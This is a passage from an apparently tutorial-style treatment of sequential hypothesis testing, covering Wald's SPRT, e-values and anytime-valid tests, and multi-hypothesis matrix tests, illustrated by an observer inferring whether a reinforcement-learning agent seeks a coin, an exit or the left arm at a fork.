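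The same error bounds hold, because the change of measure compares the probabilities of whole records and does not require independent actions. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, uses the same identity for data with quite general dependence. The bounds do require the conditional probabilities to be right. For example, a coin-seeking agent might pick an arm on the first trial, taking the exit with probability 0.2, and then repeat that choice forever. On any single trial it takes the coin arm with probability 0.8, as the simple model predicts. An observer who multiplies the single-trial probabilities as if the trials were independent will falsely reject "coin" 20% of the time instead of 1.5%.

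If the observer uses the correct conditional probabilities and the exit-seeker has the same habit, only the first choice changes Λ. It moves to 4 or 1/4 and stays there, because both hypotheses predict every later choice with certainty. The observer makes no false rejections but never reaches a verdict. In CoinRun's training levels, the two goals predicted the same behaviour, so Λ would have stayed close to 1. With dependent data, the observer therefore has to check separately that the test will end.

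The SPRT's exact optimality requires independent, identically distributed observations. So does Wald's equation in the form above, because with dependence the average gain can differ from one trial to the next. Without this assumption, a weaker result holds. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that the ratio of the SPRT's mean length to the shortest possible mean length approaches 1 as the permitted error rates approach zero, provided that the log-likelihood ratio per observation converges quickly enough to a constant under each hypothesis. Because this result describes a limit, it guarantees little at an error rate of 5%.

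### Agents that fit neither hypothesis

The results so far assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the agent instead takes each arm half the time, Λ has no tendency to move either way and reaches a threshold only by chance. The mean length at the fork then rises from 4.85 trials to 9. The increase grows quickly as the observer demands a lower error rate, because the mean time to reach a given lead by chance grows as the square of that lead. An error rate of 0.1% requires a lead of five, which takes 8.3 trials on average if the agent has one of the two goals but 25 if it chooses at random. A fixed test of the same accuracy would need only 21. Bartroff and Tartakovsky warn that in such cases the SPRT can take much longer than a fixed test.

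Statisticians often respond by declaring an indifference zone, a range of behaviour between the two hypotheses in which they accept either decision. Tartakovsky justifies this by arguing that the right decision hardly matters there and that a test often cannot identify it anyway. The zone relaxes the error limits but does not shorten the test.

The observer at the fork can limit the test's length by capping it at eleven trials. If the observer settles unfinished runs by choosing the goal that most trials favor, the test's error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.0%. If the observer instead treats an unfinished run as a failure to reject "coin", false rejections stay at 1.5% but missed rejections rise to 4.0%. Either rule keeps both error rates below 5%, and the observer can calculate them exactly for a test this small.

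Lorden designed a better-founded version in 1976, the 2-SPRT, which compares each goal with a third distribution lying between them. At the fork, that distribution can be the random chooser. The observer rejects "coin" when the record is at least 20 times as probable under random choice as under "coin", and rejects "exit" in the same way. After $n$ trials with the exit arm ahead by $d$, the first of these ratios is

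$$2^{d} \times 1.25^{\,n}$$

so the lead that the observer requires shrinks as the trials add up. It is four at the fourth trial, three at the fifth, two at the eighth and one at the eleventh, where the test must end. Lorden compared the 2-SPRT with the computed optimum for normally distributed data midway between two hypotheses and found it more than 99% efficient. The more general problem of minimising the worst mean length over all possible behaviours, which Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed in 1957, had no exact solution when Bartroff and Tartakovsky wrote.

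The table compares these designs at the fork. The error rate is the same in both directions.

| Design | Error rate | Mean trials, either goal | Mean trials, random chooser | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trials, majority | 3.3% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Eleven trials, majority | 1.2% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Eleven trials, stopping once one arm has six | 1.2% | 7.5 | 9.3 | 11 |
| SPRT (lead of three) | 1.5% | 4.8 | 9.0 | none |
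| SPRT capped at eleven, then majority | 2.0% | 4.7 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 2-SPRT | 1.8% | 5.3 | 7.2 | 11 |

In a test this short, the 2-SPRT does no better than an SPRT with a plain cap. It is more useful in stricter tests, where an uncapped SPRT can run for a long time before reaching a decision.

The SPRT ends by accepting one of the two goals even if both are wrong. This problem is more serious, and a cap does not fix it. An agent that always turns left takes each arm half the time, because the observer shuffles the sides, so the test accepts "coin" half the time and "exit" the other half. The final likelihood ratio is 64 to 1 in either case, the same as for an agent that had the accepted goal. Only the length of the run hints that both goals are wrong. A left-turner goes past eleven trials 24% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an agent with either goal, but a quarter of the left-turner's runs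 end after three trials.

The bound on false rejections depends only on the probabilities under "coin", so the test rarely rejects "coin" for a coin-seeking agent, even if "exit" was a poorly chosen alternative. The bound on missed rejections applies only to exit-seekers, so it doesn't cover the left-turner. An observer who has stopped at 64 therefore has better grounds for reporting "not a coin-seeker" than "an exit-seeker". In CoinRun, a test of "coin" against "reach the wall" could correctly reject "coin" and still accept the wrong goal, since Langosco and colleagues' agent ran through the wall when it could.

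## E-values and tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Wald's bound on false rejections depends only on the null, so it still holds if an observer drops the lower threshold and never accepts "coin". The observer can then stop at any time and for any reason, a property called anytime validity. Statisticians now build such tests from e-values. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, write that the name is only about five years old, though the underlying mathematics dates back most of a century.

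### Betting against a goal

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. Ramdas and colleagues explain the definition as a bet, and say the "e" stands for both "evidence" and "expectation".

Suppose a bookmaker is sure that the agent at the fork seeks the coin, and sells tickets on the next trial at prices that are fair if this is true. A ticket that pays £1 if the agent takes the exit arm costs 20p, and one that pays £1 if it takes the coin arm costs 80p. A bettor who suspects that the agent seeks the exit has £1, and spends 80p on exit tickets and 20p on coin tickets. That buys four exit tickets and a quarter of a coin ticket, so the bettor ends up with £4 after an exit choice and 25p after a coin choice. The same choices multiply the likelihood ratio by 4 and 1/4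 respectively. If the bookmaker is right, the expected payout is 0.2 × £4 + 0.8 × £0.25 = £1, which equals the bettor's stake.

The same sum works for any two hypotheses. If the null gives outcome $x$ the probability $p(x)$, and the alternative gives it $q(x)$, then under the null

$$E_0\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_x q(x) = 1$$

so a likelihood ratio against a fully specified null is always an e-value, whether or not the alternative is true.

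Now let the bettor stake everything again on each trial. After $n$ trials, the bettor's wealth $M_n$ is the running likelihood ratio. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and satisfies

$$E_0[M_n \mid \text{first } n-1 \text{ trials}] = M_{n-1}$$

Whatever has happened so far, a bettor facing a true null expects to have the same amount after the next trial as before it. A process with these three properties is a test martingale. An e-process is a running sequence whose value at any stopping time is an e-value, and every test martingale is one. (The broader idea matters when the null allows many distributions, as it does when the agent's competence is unknown. The e-process is then the smallest wealth among several bettors, each playing against one of the distributions.)

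A statistic can be a valid e-value after every trial and still be invalid when the observer chooses when to stop. Suppose it is 5 if the latest choice was an exit and 0 if it was a coin. Under "coin" its mean is 0.2 × 5 = 1 on every trial, so it is an e-value each time. But an observer who stops at the first exit choice will always report 5. The bettor's wealth avoids this problem because it carries forward the losses from earlier trials.

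### Ville's inequality

A bettor with no real edge is unlikely to get rich, and Jean Ville worked out how unlikely in 1939. Suppose the null is true and the bettor decides to stop betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/α. Keeping the money is itself a fair bet, so expected wealth after $n$ trials is still 1. In every run that reached the target, the bettor holds at least 1/α, and in every other run at least zero. Therefore

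$$1 \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P_0(\text{wealth reaches } 1/\alpha \text{ within } n \text{ trials})$$

The probability on the right is at most α for every $n$, however large, which gives Ville's inequality:

$$P_0(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

The proof requires that wealth never fall below zero. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after each loss and be certain to come out ahead eventually.

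At the fork, an observer with α = 5% rejects "coin" when the wealth reaches 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this is Wald's test without its lower threshold. As in the two-sided test, rejection takes a lead of three exits, which brings the wealth to 64. For a true coin-seeker, let $r$ be the chance that the exit arm ever gets one ahead. Either the first choice is an exit, or it is a coin and the exit arm must then gain two, so $r = 0.2 + 0.8r^2$ and $r = 1/4$. The chance that the exit arm gets three ahead at any point in an unlimited run is $r^3 = 1/64$, or about 1.6%.

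An exit-seeker gains 0.6 of an exit per trial on average, so by Wald's equation the test rejects "coin" after 5 trials on average. With a coin-seeker, the test usually never ends, and the observer must eventually stop without a verdict.

### What the observer may and may not do

A test based on e-values stays valid if researchers stop early, whether because the money runs out or because the result already looks clear. It also stays valid if they extend a finished study, which is harder to do with p-values. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a trial of 50 patients that ends with a p-value of 0.1, promising enough for the researchers' boss to pay for 30 more. Neither pooling the patients nor combining two p-values in the usual way gives a valid result, since the researchers added the second batch only because of the first result. Even if the boss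 cancels the extension, the p-value from the first 50 is invalid if he would have extended the trial after some other result.

The same situation arises at the fork if the agent takes the exit three times in five trials. The p-value is 0.058, just short of significance, and the bettor has £4. A colleague who gets permission for more trials a month later can start with that £4 and will reject "coin" if the exit arm gains another two. Statisticians call this optional continuation, and it works because the next bet is fair whatever led to it.

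The observer can also choose the next trial based on earlier ones. Suppose a larger coin would lower a coin-seeker's chance of taking the exit from 0.2 to 0.1, while an exit-seeker would still take it with probability 0.8. An exit choice would then multiply the wealth by 8, and a coin choice by 2/9. The observer may switch to larger coins at any point, as long as the bet uses the probabilities for the trial being run. In CoinRun, the observer could look for levels where the coin is far from the route to the end wall.

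The observer can even choose α after seeing the data, though the guarantee then changes form. For example, an observer who planned to test at 5% may see that the wealth has reached £120 and want to report a rejection at 1%. Chugg and colleagues explain that e-values still control a kind of average error in this case. If the observer rejects only when the wealth is at least 1/α, then 1/α never exceeds the wealth. So if studies without a rejection count as zero, the average of 1/α across all studies of true nulls is at most 1, which ordinary p-values don't guarantee.

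A bettor must choose each bet before seeing the outcome. Suppose an observer keeps two accounts at the fork, one betting on an exit-seeker and the other on an unusually reliable coin-seeker that takes the exit only 5% of the time. The second account multiplies its money by 0.25 after an exit and 1.1875 after a coin. If the observer uses the larger of the two accounts' factors on each trial, the expected factor for a true coin-seeker is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.1875 = 1.75 instead of 1. After ten trials, the expected wealth calculated this way is about 270. Ramdas and colleagues call this kind of abuse "e-hacking" and admit that e-values don't prevent it, although the betting interpretation may make it easier to spot.

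Discarding bad runs causes a similar problem. Suppose an observer abandons a run whenever the coin arm gets three ahead and starts again with a new £1. Each run falsely rejects "coin" with probability 1/65, so the chance of at least one false rejection in twenty runs is 27%. The test stays valid if the observer either carries the losses into the next run or divides the original £1 among the twenty runs and adds up what remains.

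The observer must also place each bet before learning anything about its outcome that the null's probabilities don't account for. If the observer bets after seeing the agent lean towards the exit arm, the bet is no longer fair.

### How to bet

A bettor could stake the £1 in many ways, and all of them would be safe. They differ in how fast the money grows when the null is false. A bet that wastes nothing puts a share $r(x)$ of the wealth on each outcome and multiplies the wealth by $r(x)/p(x)$. If the outcomes really follow $q$, the expected change in log-wealth is

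$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{r(x)}{p(x)} = D(q\,\|\,p) - D(q\,\|\,r)$$

where $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. The term subtracted is never negative, and it is zero only when $r = q$. So the best shares are the true probabilities, and the resulting factor is the likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this bet log-optimal. At the fork, log-wealth grows by 0.83 per trial with an exit-seeker, which means that the money typically more than doubles each time.

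Maximising expected wealth would be a mistake, because it would mean spending everything on exit tickets, which either multiplies the money by 5 or loses it all. With an exit-seeker, the expected factor is 4 per trial, better than the 3.25 from the log-optimal bet. But a single coin choice leaves the bettor with nothing, and 89% of exit-seekers would make one within ten trials. Each trial multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, and over a long run the average gain in log-wealth determines how rich the bettor gets. Ramdas and colleagues also cite Leo Breiman's 1961 result that, for independent, identically distributed trials, the log-optimal bet minimises the average time needed to reach 1/α in the limit as α becomes small.

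All this assumes that the observer knows how often an exit-seeker takes the exit. If not, one solution is a mixture: divide the £1 among many bettors, each backing a different exit probability, and add up their money. With the £1 spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, the wealth after $x$ exits and $y$ coins is

$$\frac{x!\,y!\,/\,(x+y+1)!}{0.2^{\,x}\;0.8^{\,y}}$$

The other common solution is a plug-in estimate, in which the bettor estimates the exit probability from the trials so far and stakes accordingly. Here the two solutions agree, because the even mixture is equivalent to staking a share $(x+1)/(x+y+2)$ on the exit. Using the plain observed frequency would be dangerous, since after one exit choice the bettor would stake everything on a second and lose it all if the next choice were different.

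When the agent is an exit-seeker, the mixture needs few or no extra trials to reject "coin". At α = 5% it needs none, because the simple likelihood ratio jumps from 16 to 64 in the trial where it passes the threshold of 20. At α = 0.1%, the mixture needs an unbroken run of six exits instead of five. Unlike the simple likelihood ratio, the mixture can also detect agents that fit neither goal, such as the one that always turns left. After ten exits and ten coins, the simple likelihood ratio is exactly 1, while the mixture is worth £23, enough to reject "coin" at α = 5%.

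But an even mixture will also reject "coin" after 29 coin choices in a row. This is because the null in this example fixes the agent's competence as well as its goal, and an agent with β = ln 4 should have taken the exit at least once by then. An observer who only wants to catch agents that take the exit too often should spread the mixture only over exit probabilities above 0.2.

A poor guess about the alternative makes the test slower to reject but doesn't raise the rate of false rejections, whereas a mistake about the null's probabilities can. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) had to estimate both sides of the ratio from data, so it could not rely on a threshold of 1/α and instead set one using a separate sample of labelled runs.

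### Combining and converting e-values

Two e-values can be multiplied if they come from separate trials, as when a bettor reinvests winnings, but not if they come from the same trials. For example, squaring the single-trial ratio at the fork gives 16 or 1/16, whose mean under "coin" is 3.25, while an e-value's mean can be at most 1. The safe way to combine e-values from overlapping data is to average them, which corresponds to splitting the starting money between two bettors. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that when nothing is known about how the e-values depend on one another, no rule that treats them all alike can give a higher value than the plain average, except where that rule's result is 1 or less and so useless as evidence.

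They also show how to convert between e-values and p-values. The reciprocal of an e-value (capped at 1) is a valid p-value, and no other conversion does better in general. £64 therefore corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. For a running test, Ramdas and colleagues take the reciprocal of the highest wealth so far, which gives a p-value that the observer may check after every trial.

The reciprocal of a p-value, on the other hand, is too large to be an e-value. A valid conversion needs a decreasing function whose area between 0 and 1 is at most 1. A simple family is

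$$f(p) = \kappa\, p^{\,\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With κ = 1/2, the p-value of 0.033 for five exits in ten trials becomes an e-value of 2.8, and converting that back gives a p-value of 0.36. To reach an e-value of 20, the original p-value would have to be about 0.0006. The observer must choose κ beforehand. Some statisticians report the largest value that any κ would give, but Vovk and Wang warn that this is an optimistic upper bound, not an e-value. Conversion is useful when an old result exists only as a p-value, but if the original choices are available, it is better to bet on them directly.

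### When the wealth stays low

Failing to reject "coin" is not the same as accepting it. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bettor who never bets, and so finishes with £1 whatever the agent does. A poorly chosen bet can lose money even when the null is false. Suppose an agent takes the exit in 40% of trials, twice as often as "coin" predicts. An observer who bets on an exit rate of 80% will typically lose about a quarter of their money per trial. Their wealth shrinks towards zero because the agent's behaviour is closer to "coin" than to "exit", although both hypotheses are wrong.

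To get evidence against "exit", the observer runs a second e-process with "exit" as the null. At the fork, this is the reciprocal of the first, and it rejects "exit" when the coin arm leads by three. Stopping at the first rejection gives Wald's two-sided test again. An observer who continues can reject both goals. Because the agent cannot have both, the chance of rejecting its true goal is still at most 5%, with no correction for running two tests. With the even mixture in each direction, the left-turner's ten exits and ten coins are worth £23 against "coin" and £23 against "exit", enough to reject both, whereas Wald's test would have had to accept one of them.

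Rejecting "exit" does not rule out any other goal. To get positive support for "coin", an observer can restate it as a claim about behaviour, such as "the agent takes the coin arm more than 70% of the time", and try to reject the hypothesis that the rate is 70% or less. This is much slower. If the agent's true rate is 80%, a bet on 80% against 70% takes about 120 trials on average to reach £20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-sided approach, with one e-process to show that a system has a weak spot and another to show that the auditor's search will not find one.

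### The price, and the objections

Tests that can stop at any time usually have less power, meaning a lower chance of rejecting a false null, than tests run once at the end. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives figures for 100 normally distributed observations whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations from the null. An ordinary test run after all 100 observations rejects the null 91% of the time. The likelihood-ratio test, which can reject after any observation, does so 79% of the time even when it uses the true mean as its alternative. If it has to estimate the mean by maximum likelihood as the data arrive, the figure falls to 47%.

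The loss is smaller at the fork, where the evidence is strong. The fixed ten-trial test rejects "coin" for 99.4% of exit-seekers. The anytime-valid test does so for 93.4% within ten trials, but it uses only 4.8 trials on average. Which test needs less data therefore depends on whether the observer counts the longest run or the average one. For normally distributed data, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) show in *Safe Testing* that an e-value built for a given sample size can reach 20 when the mean is about 2.72 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary test. Reaching that threshold with the same observed mean takes almost twice as much data. Yet when they allowed early stopping in a version of the t-test, the average amount of data was about the same as for the standard test. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*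 (2021) reports a similar result for comparisons of proportions.

A group-sequential design is often the better choice for an observer who can keep to a schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends such designs for planned looks when power matters most. It also recommends running an e-process alongside them as a record that stays valid if the schedule changes or the trial overruns.

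Koning and van Meer argue that any test with a planned end can be made anytime-valid without losing power. Their method starts with an ordinary test and, after each observation, calculates the probability under the null that it will eventually reject. This running probability is an anytime-valid test, and it agrees with the original test at the end. For the ten-trial test at the fork, it begins at 0.033. After three exits in a row, it is 0.42, the chance that a coin-seeker would take at least two more exits in the remaining seven trials. It reaches 1 at the fifth exit, whenever that comes. An observer forced to stop at 0.42 could use it as the significance level for a new test, and the overall chance of a false rejection would still be 3.3%.

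They conclude that traditional testing already allowed optional stopping and continuation, without explicit use of e-values. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* likewise finds that e-value tests are formally equivalent to clinical trial methods that allow changes of plan midway. This seems right as mathematics, and dividing the running probability by 0.033 turns it into a bettor's wealth. But the choice of bet still matters after the planned end. At the sixth coin choice, the ten-trial test can no longer reject, so its running probability drops to zero and stays there. The likelihood ratio after four exits and six coins is 1/16, which can still grow if the observer continues. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) makes the general point that an e-value that maximises power at a fixed time will sometimes be zero, which makes it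 useless for continuing by multiplication.

Log-optimality is also disputable, because few observers have unlimited trials. Suppose the bettor has £4 with one trial left. The log-optimal bet can raise this to only £16, which is too little to reject "coin". Staking everything on the exit gives a chance of £20 and a rejection, and the error guarantee still holds because the bettor chose the stake before the trial. Baas (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, works out such bets for clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Given the current wealth, the maximum number of patients and α, the method finds the bets that maximise power or minimise the expected number of patients. In exact calculations, these designs performed better than log-optimal betting and were competitive with standard designs. An observer with a firm budget of ten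 or twenty trials should probably bet this way.

A more basic complaint is that the same record can yield many different e-values. Suppose four bettors choose their bets before ten trials at the fork, and the agent then takes each arm five times.

| Bet against "coin" | Wealth after five exits and five coins |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for "exit" | £1.00 |
| Ten-trial p-value, converted with κ = 1/2 | £2.76 |
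| Even mixture over exit probabilities | £3.44 |
| Everything on "at least five exits" | £30.49 |

All four are valid, but only the last rejects "coin". Chugg and colleagues reply that e-values are hardly unusual in depending on a choice, since p-values depend on the choice of test and Bayesian results on the choice of prior. They concede that the choice is somewhat clearer for p-values, because statisticians who use them broadly agree to judge them by their power, while e-value researchers agree less about judging e-values by their growth.

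As a partial remedy, Ramdas and colleagues suggest that a journal could ask for the bet in advance and refuse it if the alternative hypothesis it implies is implausible. Every bet implies an alternative, which anyone can recover by multiplying the null's probabilities by the payouts. The £30 bet implies an agent that behaves like a coin-seeker except that it always takes the exit at least five times in ten, and few observers would defend that as a description of any goal.

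## Choosing among three or more goals

If an agent always turns left, an observer who runs one e-process against "coin" and another against "exit" can reject both goals and still not know what the agent is doing. To find out, the observer has to add a third goal, "take the left arm", and choose among the three.

An agent with this goal values the left arm at 1 and the right arm at 0. If it is as competent as the others, it goes left with probability 0.8 wherever the coin is. The observer places the coin on the left or right at random, with the exit in the other arm. The three goals then give these probabilities of going left:

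| Goal | Coin on the left | Coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "coin" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "exit" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "left" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The goals "coin" and "left" predict the same behaviour when the coin is on the left, and "exit" and "left" predict the same behaviour when the coin is on the right. Only "coin" and "exit" predict different behaviour on every trial.

### Why three separate tests are not enough

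Running Wald's test separately on each pair of three goals can produce contradictory verdicts. Suppose the goals are "coin", "exit" and "left", and each test stops when one goal becomes 64 times as probable as the other. The agent takes the exit on the first three trials, two with the coin on the left and one with it on the right, and the test of "coin" against "exit" selects "exit". The agent then takes the coin nine times in a row, five times on the left and four times on the right. By the end of this run, the other two tests have selected "coin" over "left" and "left" over "exit", so each goal has been selected once and rejected once.

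Such a run would be rare, but the observer needs a rule for it. The problem comes from ending the first test after three trials. Over all twelve trials, the agent took nine coins and three exits, which makes "coin" 4,096 times as probable as "exit".

*Bayesian Optimal Sequential Multi-Hypothesis Testing in Exponential Families* (Wang, 2015) reviews several procedures that run pairwise tests in parallel. An early one, by Sobel and Wald, used two tests to choose among three possible means of a normal distribution. All such procedures need extra rules to settle conflicts between the tests, and Wang remarks that their designers paid little attention to optimality.

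### Designs that keep every comparison open

Let $\Lambda_{ij}$ be the probability of the whole record under goal $i$ divided by its probability under goal $j$. Better designs keep updating all of these ratios until one goal is ahead of every other.

- Armitage, who later calculated the error rates for repeated looks, proposed a pairwise test in 1950. After each trial, the observer updates the ratio for every pair. If some goal is ahead of all its rivals by the required factor at the same moment, the observer stops and accepts it. Otherwise, the observer runs another trial.
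- Baum and Veeravalli's posterior-threshold test of 1994 starts with a prior probability for each goal. After each trial, the observer multiplies each prior by the probability of the record under that goal and divides by the total. The observer stops when one goal's share exceeds a set level, such as 95%, and accepts that goal.
- The matrix test gives Armitage's idea its general form. The observer chooses a threshold $A_{ij}$ for each ordered pair, and accepts goal $i$ at the first trial where $\Lambda_{ij} \ge A_{ij}$ for every rival $j$. Three goals need six thresholds, which make up the matrix. With two goals, this is Wald's test.

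Suppose the coin is on the right for the first three trials and the agent takes it each time. These choices are 64 times as probable under "coin" as under either rival, so Armitage's test with a threshold of 40 accepts "coin". With equal priors, the posterior probability of "coin" is 64/66, or 97%, so a rule that requires a posterior of 95% accepts it too.

The posterior test compares the leading goal's probability with the combined probability of all its rivals, so a rival that is already far behind has little effect. But the posterior test limits only the error rate averaged over the prior, whereas the matrix test limits the error rate separately for each possible true goal.

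### How the thresholds grow with the number of goals

The error bound for the matrix test uses the same change of measure as the bound for Wald's. If the agent's true goal is $j$, every record that leads the test to accept a wrong goal $i$ is at least $A_{ij}$ times as probable under $i$ as under $j$, so

$$P_j(\text{accept } i) \le \frac{P_i(\text{accept } i)}{A_{ij}} \le \frac{1}{A_{ij}}$$

With $M$ goals on the list, the test can go wrong in $M-1$ ways. If all the thresholds equal $A$, then

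$$P_j(\text{accept any wrong goal}) \le \frac{M-1}{A}$$

so $A = (M-1)/\alpha$ keeps the total error rate at or below α. The table shows the thresholds for α = 5%. The last column gives the lead they require when each choice multiplies or divides the ratio by 4, as at the fork.

| Goals on the list | Threshold | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 |
| 11 | 200 | 4 |
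| 101 | 2,000 | 6 |
| 1,001 | 20,000 | 8 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. Adding a third goal at the fork does not increase it, because a lead of three already brings the ratio to 64, which keeps the chance of choosing a wrong goal to at most 2/64, or 3.1%.

An observer may care about one kind of error much more than the others. For a designer who intended the agent to seek coins, the worst mistake is probably approving one that doesn't. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) lets each goal have its own threshold for this reason. If the test accepts "coin" only when it is 20 times as probable as every rival, an agent with any rival goal has at most a 5% chance of passing as a coin-seeker. This threshold does not depend on the number of rivals. The factor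 $M-1$ is needed only to limit the chance of mistaking a true coin-seeker for something else, because each rival adds another way for that to happen.

### The nearest rival sets the length

When goal $i$ is true, the logarithm of $\Lambda_{ij}$ rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{ij}$ per trial. By Wald's equation, it therefore needs about $\ln A / D_{ij}$ trials to reach the threshold. The test can't accept $i$ until the slowest of these ratios arrives, and with equal thresholds that is the one for the rival whose predictions are closest to the agent's behaviour. For small α, the mean length is roughly

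$$E_i[N] \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\min_{j \ne i} D_{ij}}$$

No test with the same error rate can do much better, because any such test must at least distinguish the true goal from this closest alternative.

At the fork, the divergence between "coin" and "exit" is 0.83 on every trial. Between "coin" and "left", it is 0.83 when the coin is on the right and zero when the coin is on the left, which averages 0.42. A lead of three still takes five informative trials on average, and only half the trials are informative about "left", so the observer eliminates "exit" after about 5 trials and "left" after about 10, when the test ends. The figures are the same for an exit-seeker, whose choices resemble those "left" predicts when the coin is on the right.

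For an agent whose goal is "left", both rivals are equally near. The formula again gives 10 trials if we replace $\ln(1/\alpha)$ with $\ln 64$, because the test actually stops when the ratio reaches 64. But the observer must wait until "left" is far enough ahead of both rivals at once, which takes about 14 trials. This difference becomes a negligible fraction of the test's length as α approaches zero, but it is substantial at 5%.

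The balance of trials matters as much as their number. If the coin were on the right in only one trial in fifty, ruling out "left" for a coin-seeker would take about 250 trials. If the coin were always on the left, "coin" and "left" would predict identical behaviour, and their ratio would stay at exactly 1. The observer could still rule out "exit" after about 5 trials, but the test would never accept either of the other two goals, and the observer could report only that neither had been ruled out. CoinRun's training levels also failed to separate two possible goals.

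Adding one rival that resembles the true goal lengthens the test much more than adding several that don't. Suppose the observer adds a fourth goal, "coin, with a slight preference for the left". An agent with this goal takes the coin with probability 0.8 when it is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. The average divergence of "coin" from this goal is about 0.013 per trial, so telling them apart takes more than 300 trials. An observer should therefore decide beforehand whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, both versions can go into one composite hypothesis.

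The nearest rival also doesn't always determine the length of the test when the thresholds differ. In Tartakovsky's general rule, the length depends on whichever rival has the largest ratio of $\ln(1/\alpha_{ji})$ to $D_{ij}$. Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the permitted chance of accepting goal $i$ when goal $j$ is true. Suppose the observer is willing to mistake a left-taker for a coin-seeker one time in twenty, but an exit-seeker only one time in a million. The rule then gives about 7 trials to eliminate "left" and 17 to eliminate "exit", so "exit" determines the length even though it is the easier goal to distinguish.

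The formula also leaves out the number of goals, $M$, because $\ln(M-1)$ becomes small relative to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At practical error rates, $\ln(M-1)$ may be the larger term. For 1,001 goals and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is 20,000 and its logarithm is 9.9, compared with 3.0 for the threshold of 20 that suffices for two goals.

### How close these tests come to the best possible

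Wald's test needs the fewest trials on average under both of its hypotheses, but no one has found a test that does exactly this for three or more hypotheses. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call the problem of minimising the average number of trials under every hypothesis unmanageable, even when observations are independent and identically distributed.

The method used to prove Wald's test optimal is much harder to apply with three goals, because the observer must track two posterior probabilities instead of one and find the boundaries of regions in a plane. Each additional goal adds a dimension, and the computation soon becomes impractical.

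Wang found that a computer can work out the best test for many common distributions, given a prior and a set of penalties. If all the hypotheses belong to one exponential family, such as the normal or binomial distributions, a few running totals determine every posterior probability. These totals usually have only one or two dimensions, however many hypotheses there are, which keeps the calculation manageable. In Wang's simulations, this test could do substantially better than a standard multi-hypothesis test when the hypotheses were hard to distinguish and delay was heavily penalized. The fork is similarly simple, because two leads, one for coins on the left and one for coins on the right, determine all three ratios.

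Lorden proved in 1977 that, with suitably chosen thresholds, the gap between the matrix test's mean length and the minimum shrinks to zero under every hypothesis as the permitted error rates approach zero. The threshold $(M-1)/\alpha$ is not precise enough because it does not correct for overshoot. The theorem also requires independent, identically distributed observations and log-likelihood ratios with finite variance. The fork with random placement meets these conditions if each observation records both the coin's position and the agent's choice.

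In *Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests* (1999), Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli studied two tests, one based on posteriors and one on likelihood ratios. They proved that both are asymptotically optimal for the mean number of observations and for the mean of any positive power of that number. The higher powers matter to an observer who worries about very long runs, because those runs dominate their means. They also extended the results to some correlated observations.

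Tartakovsky's 2024 paper extends Lai's result on dependent data from Wald's test to the matrix test, under a similar condition on how quickly the average log-likelihood ratio converges. The log-likelihood ratio can also be divided by a growth rate other than the number of observations. The result is weaker than Lorden's because the mean length can exceed the shortest possible mean length by many trials even as the ratio of the two approaches 1. Tartakovsky considers the stronger result practically impossible to obtain for dependent data.

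The same paper covers composite hypotheses, such as one goal at any level of competence. For each goal, the observer divides the probability of the record averaged over all the behaviour models on the list by its probability under the best-fitting version of that goal. A large ratio rules out every version of the goal, and the test stops when only one goal remains. Tartakovsky proves that the error bound of $1/A$ for each pair of goals holds for every version of the true goal, and that the test is asymptotically optimal under a stronger form of the same condition.

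### Choosing the next trial

Random placement wastes half the trials when the only remaining question is whether the agent seeks the coin or the left arm. Herman Chernoff proposed a remedy in 1959. After each trial, the observer finds the goal that currently fits best, and then picks the kind of trial that best separates this goal from its rivals. If no single kind separates it from all of them, the observer chooses at random between kinds, with probabilities $q(u)$ that make the smallest average divergence as large as possible:

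$$\max_{q}\; \min_{j \ne i} \sum_u q(u)\, D_{ij}^{\,u}$$

Here $i$ is the leading goal and $D_{ij}^{\,u}$ is its divergence from goal $j$ on a trial of kind $u$.

At the fork, the rule works as follows:

- If "coin" leads, put the coin on the right, where a coin-seeker behaves differently from both rivals.
- If "exit" leads, put the coin on the left, for the same reason.
- If "left" leads, use each side half the time, since one side separates it from "exit" and the other from "coin".

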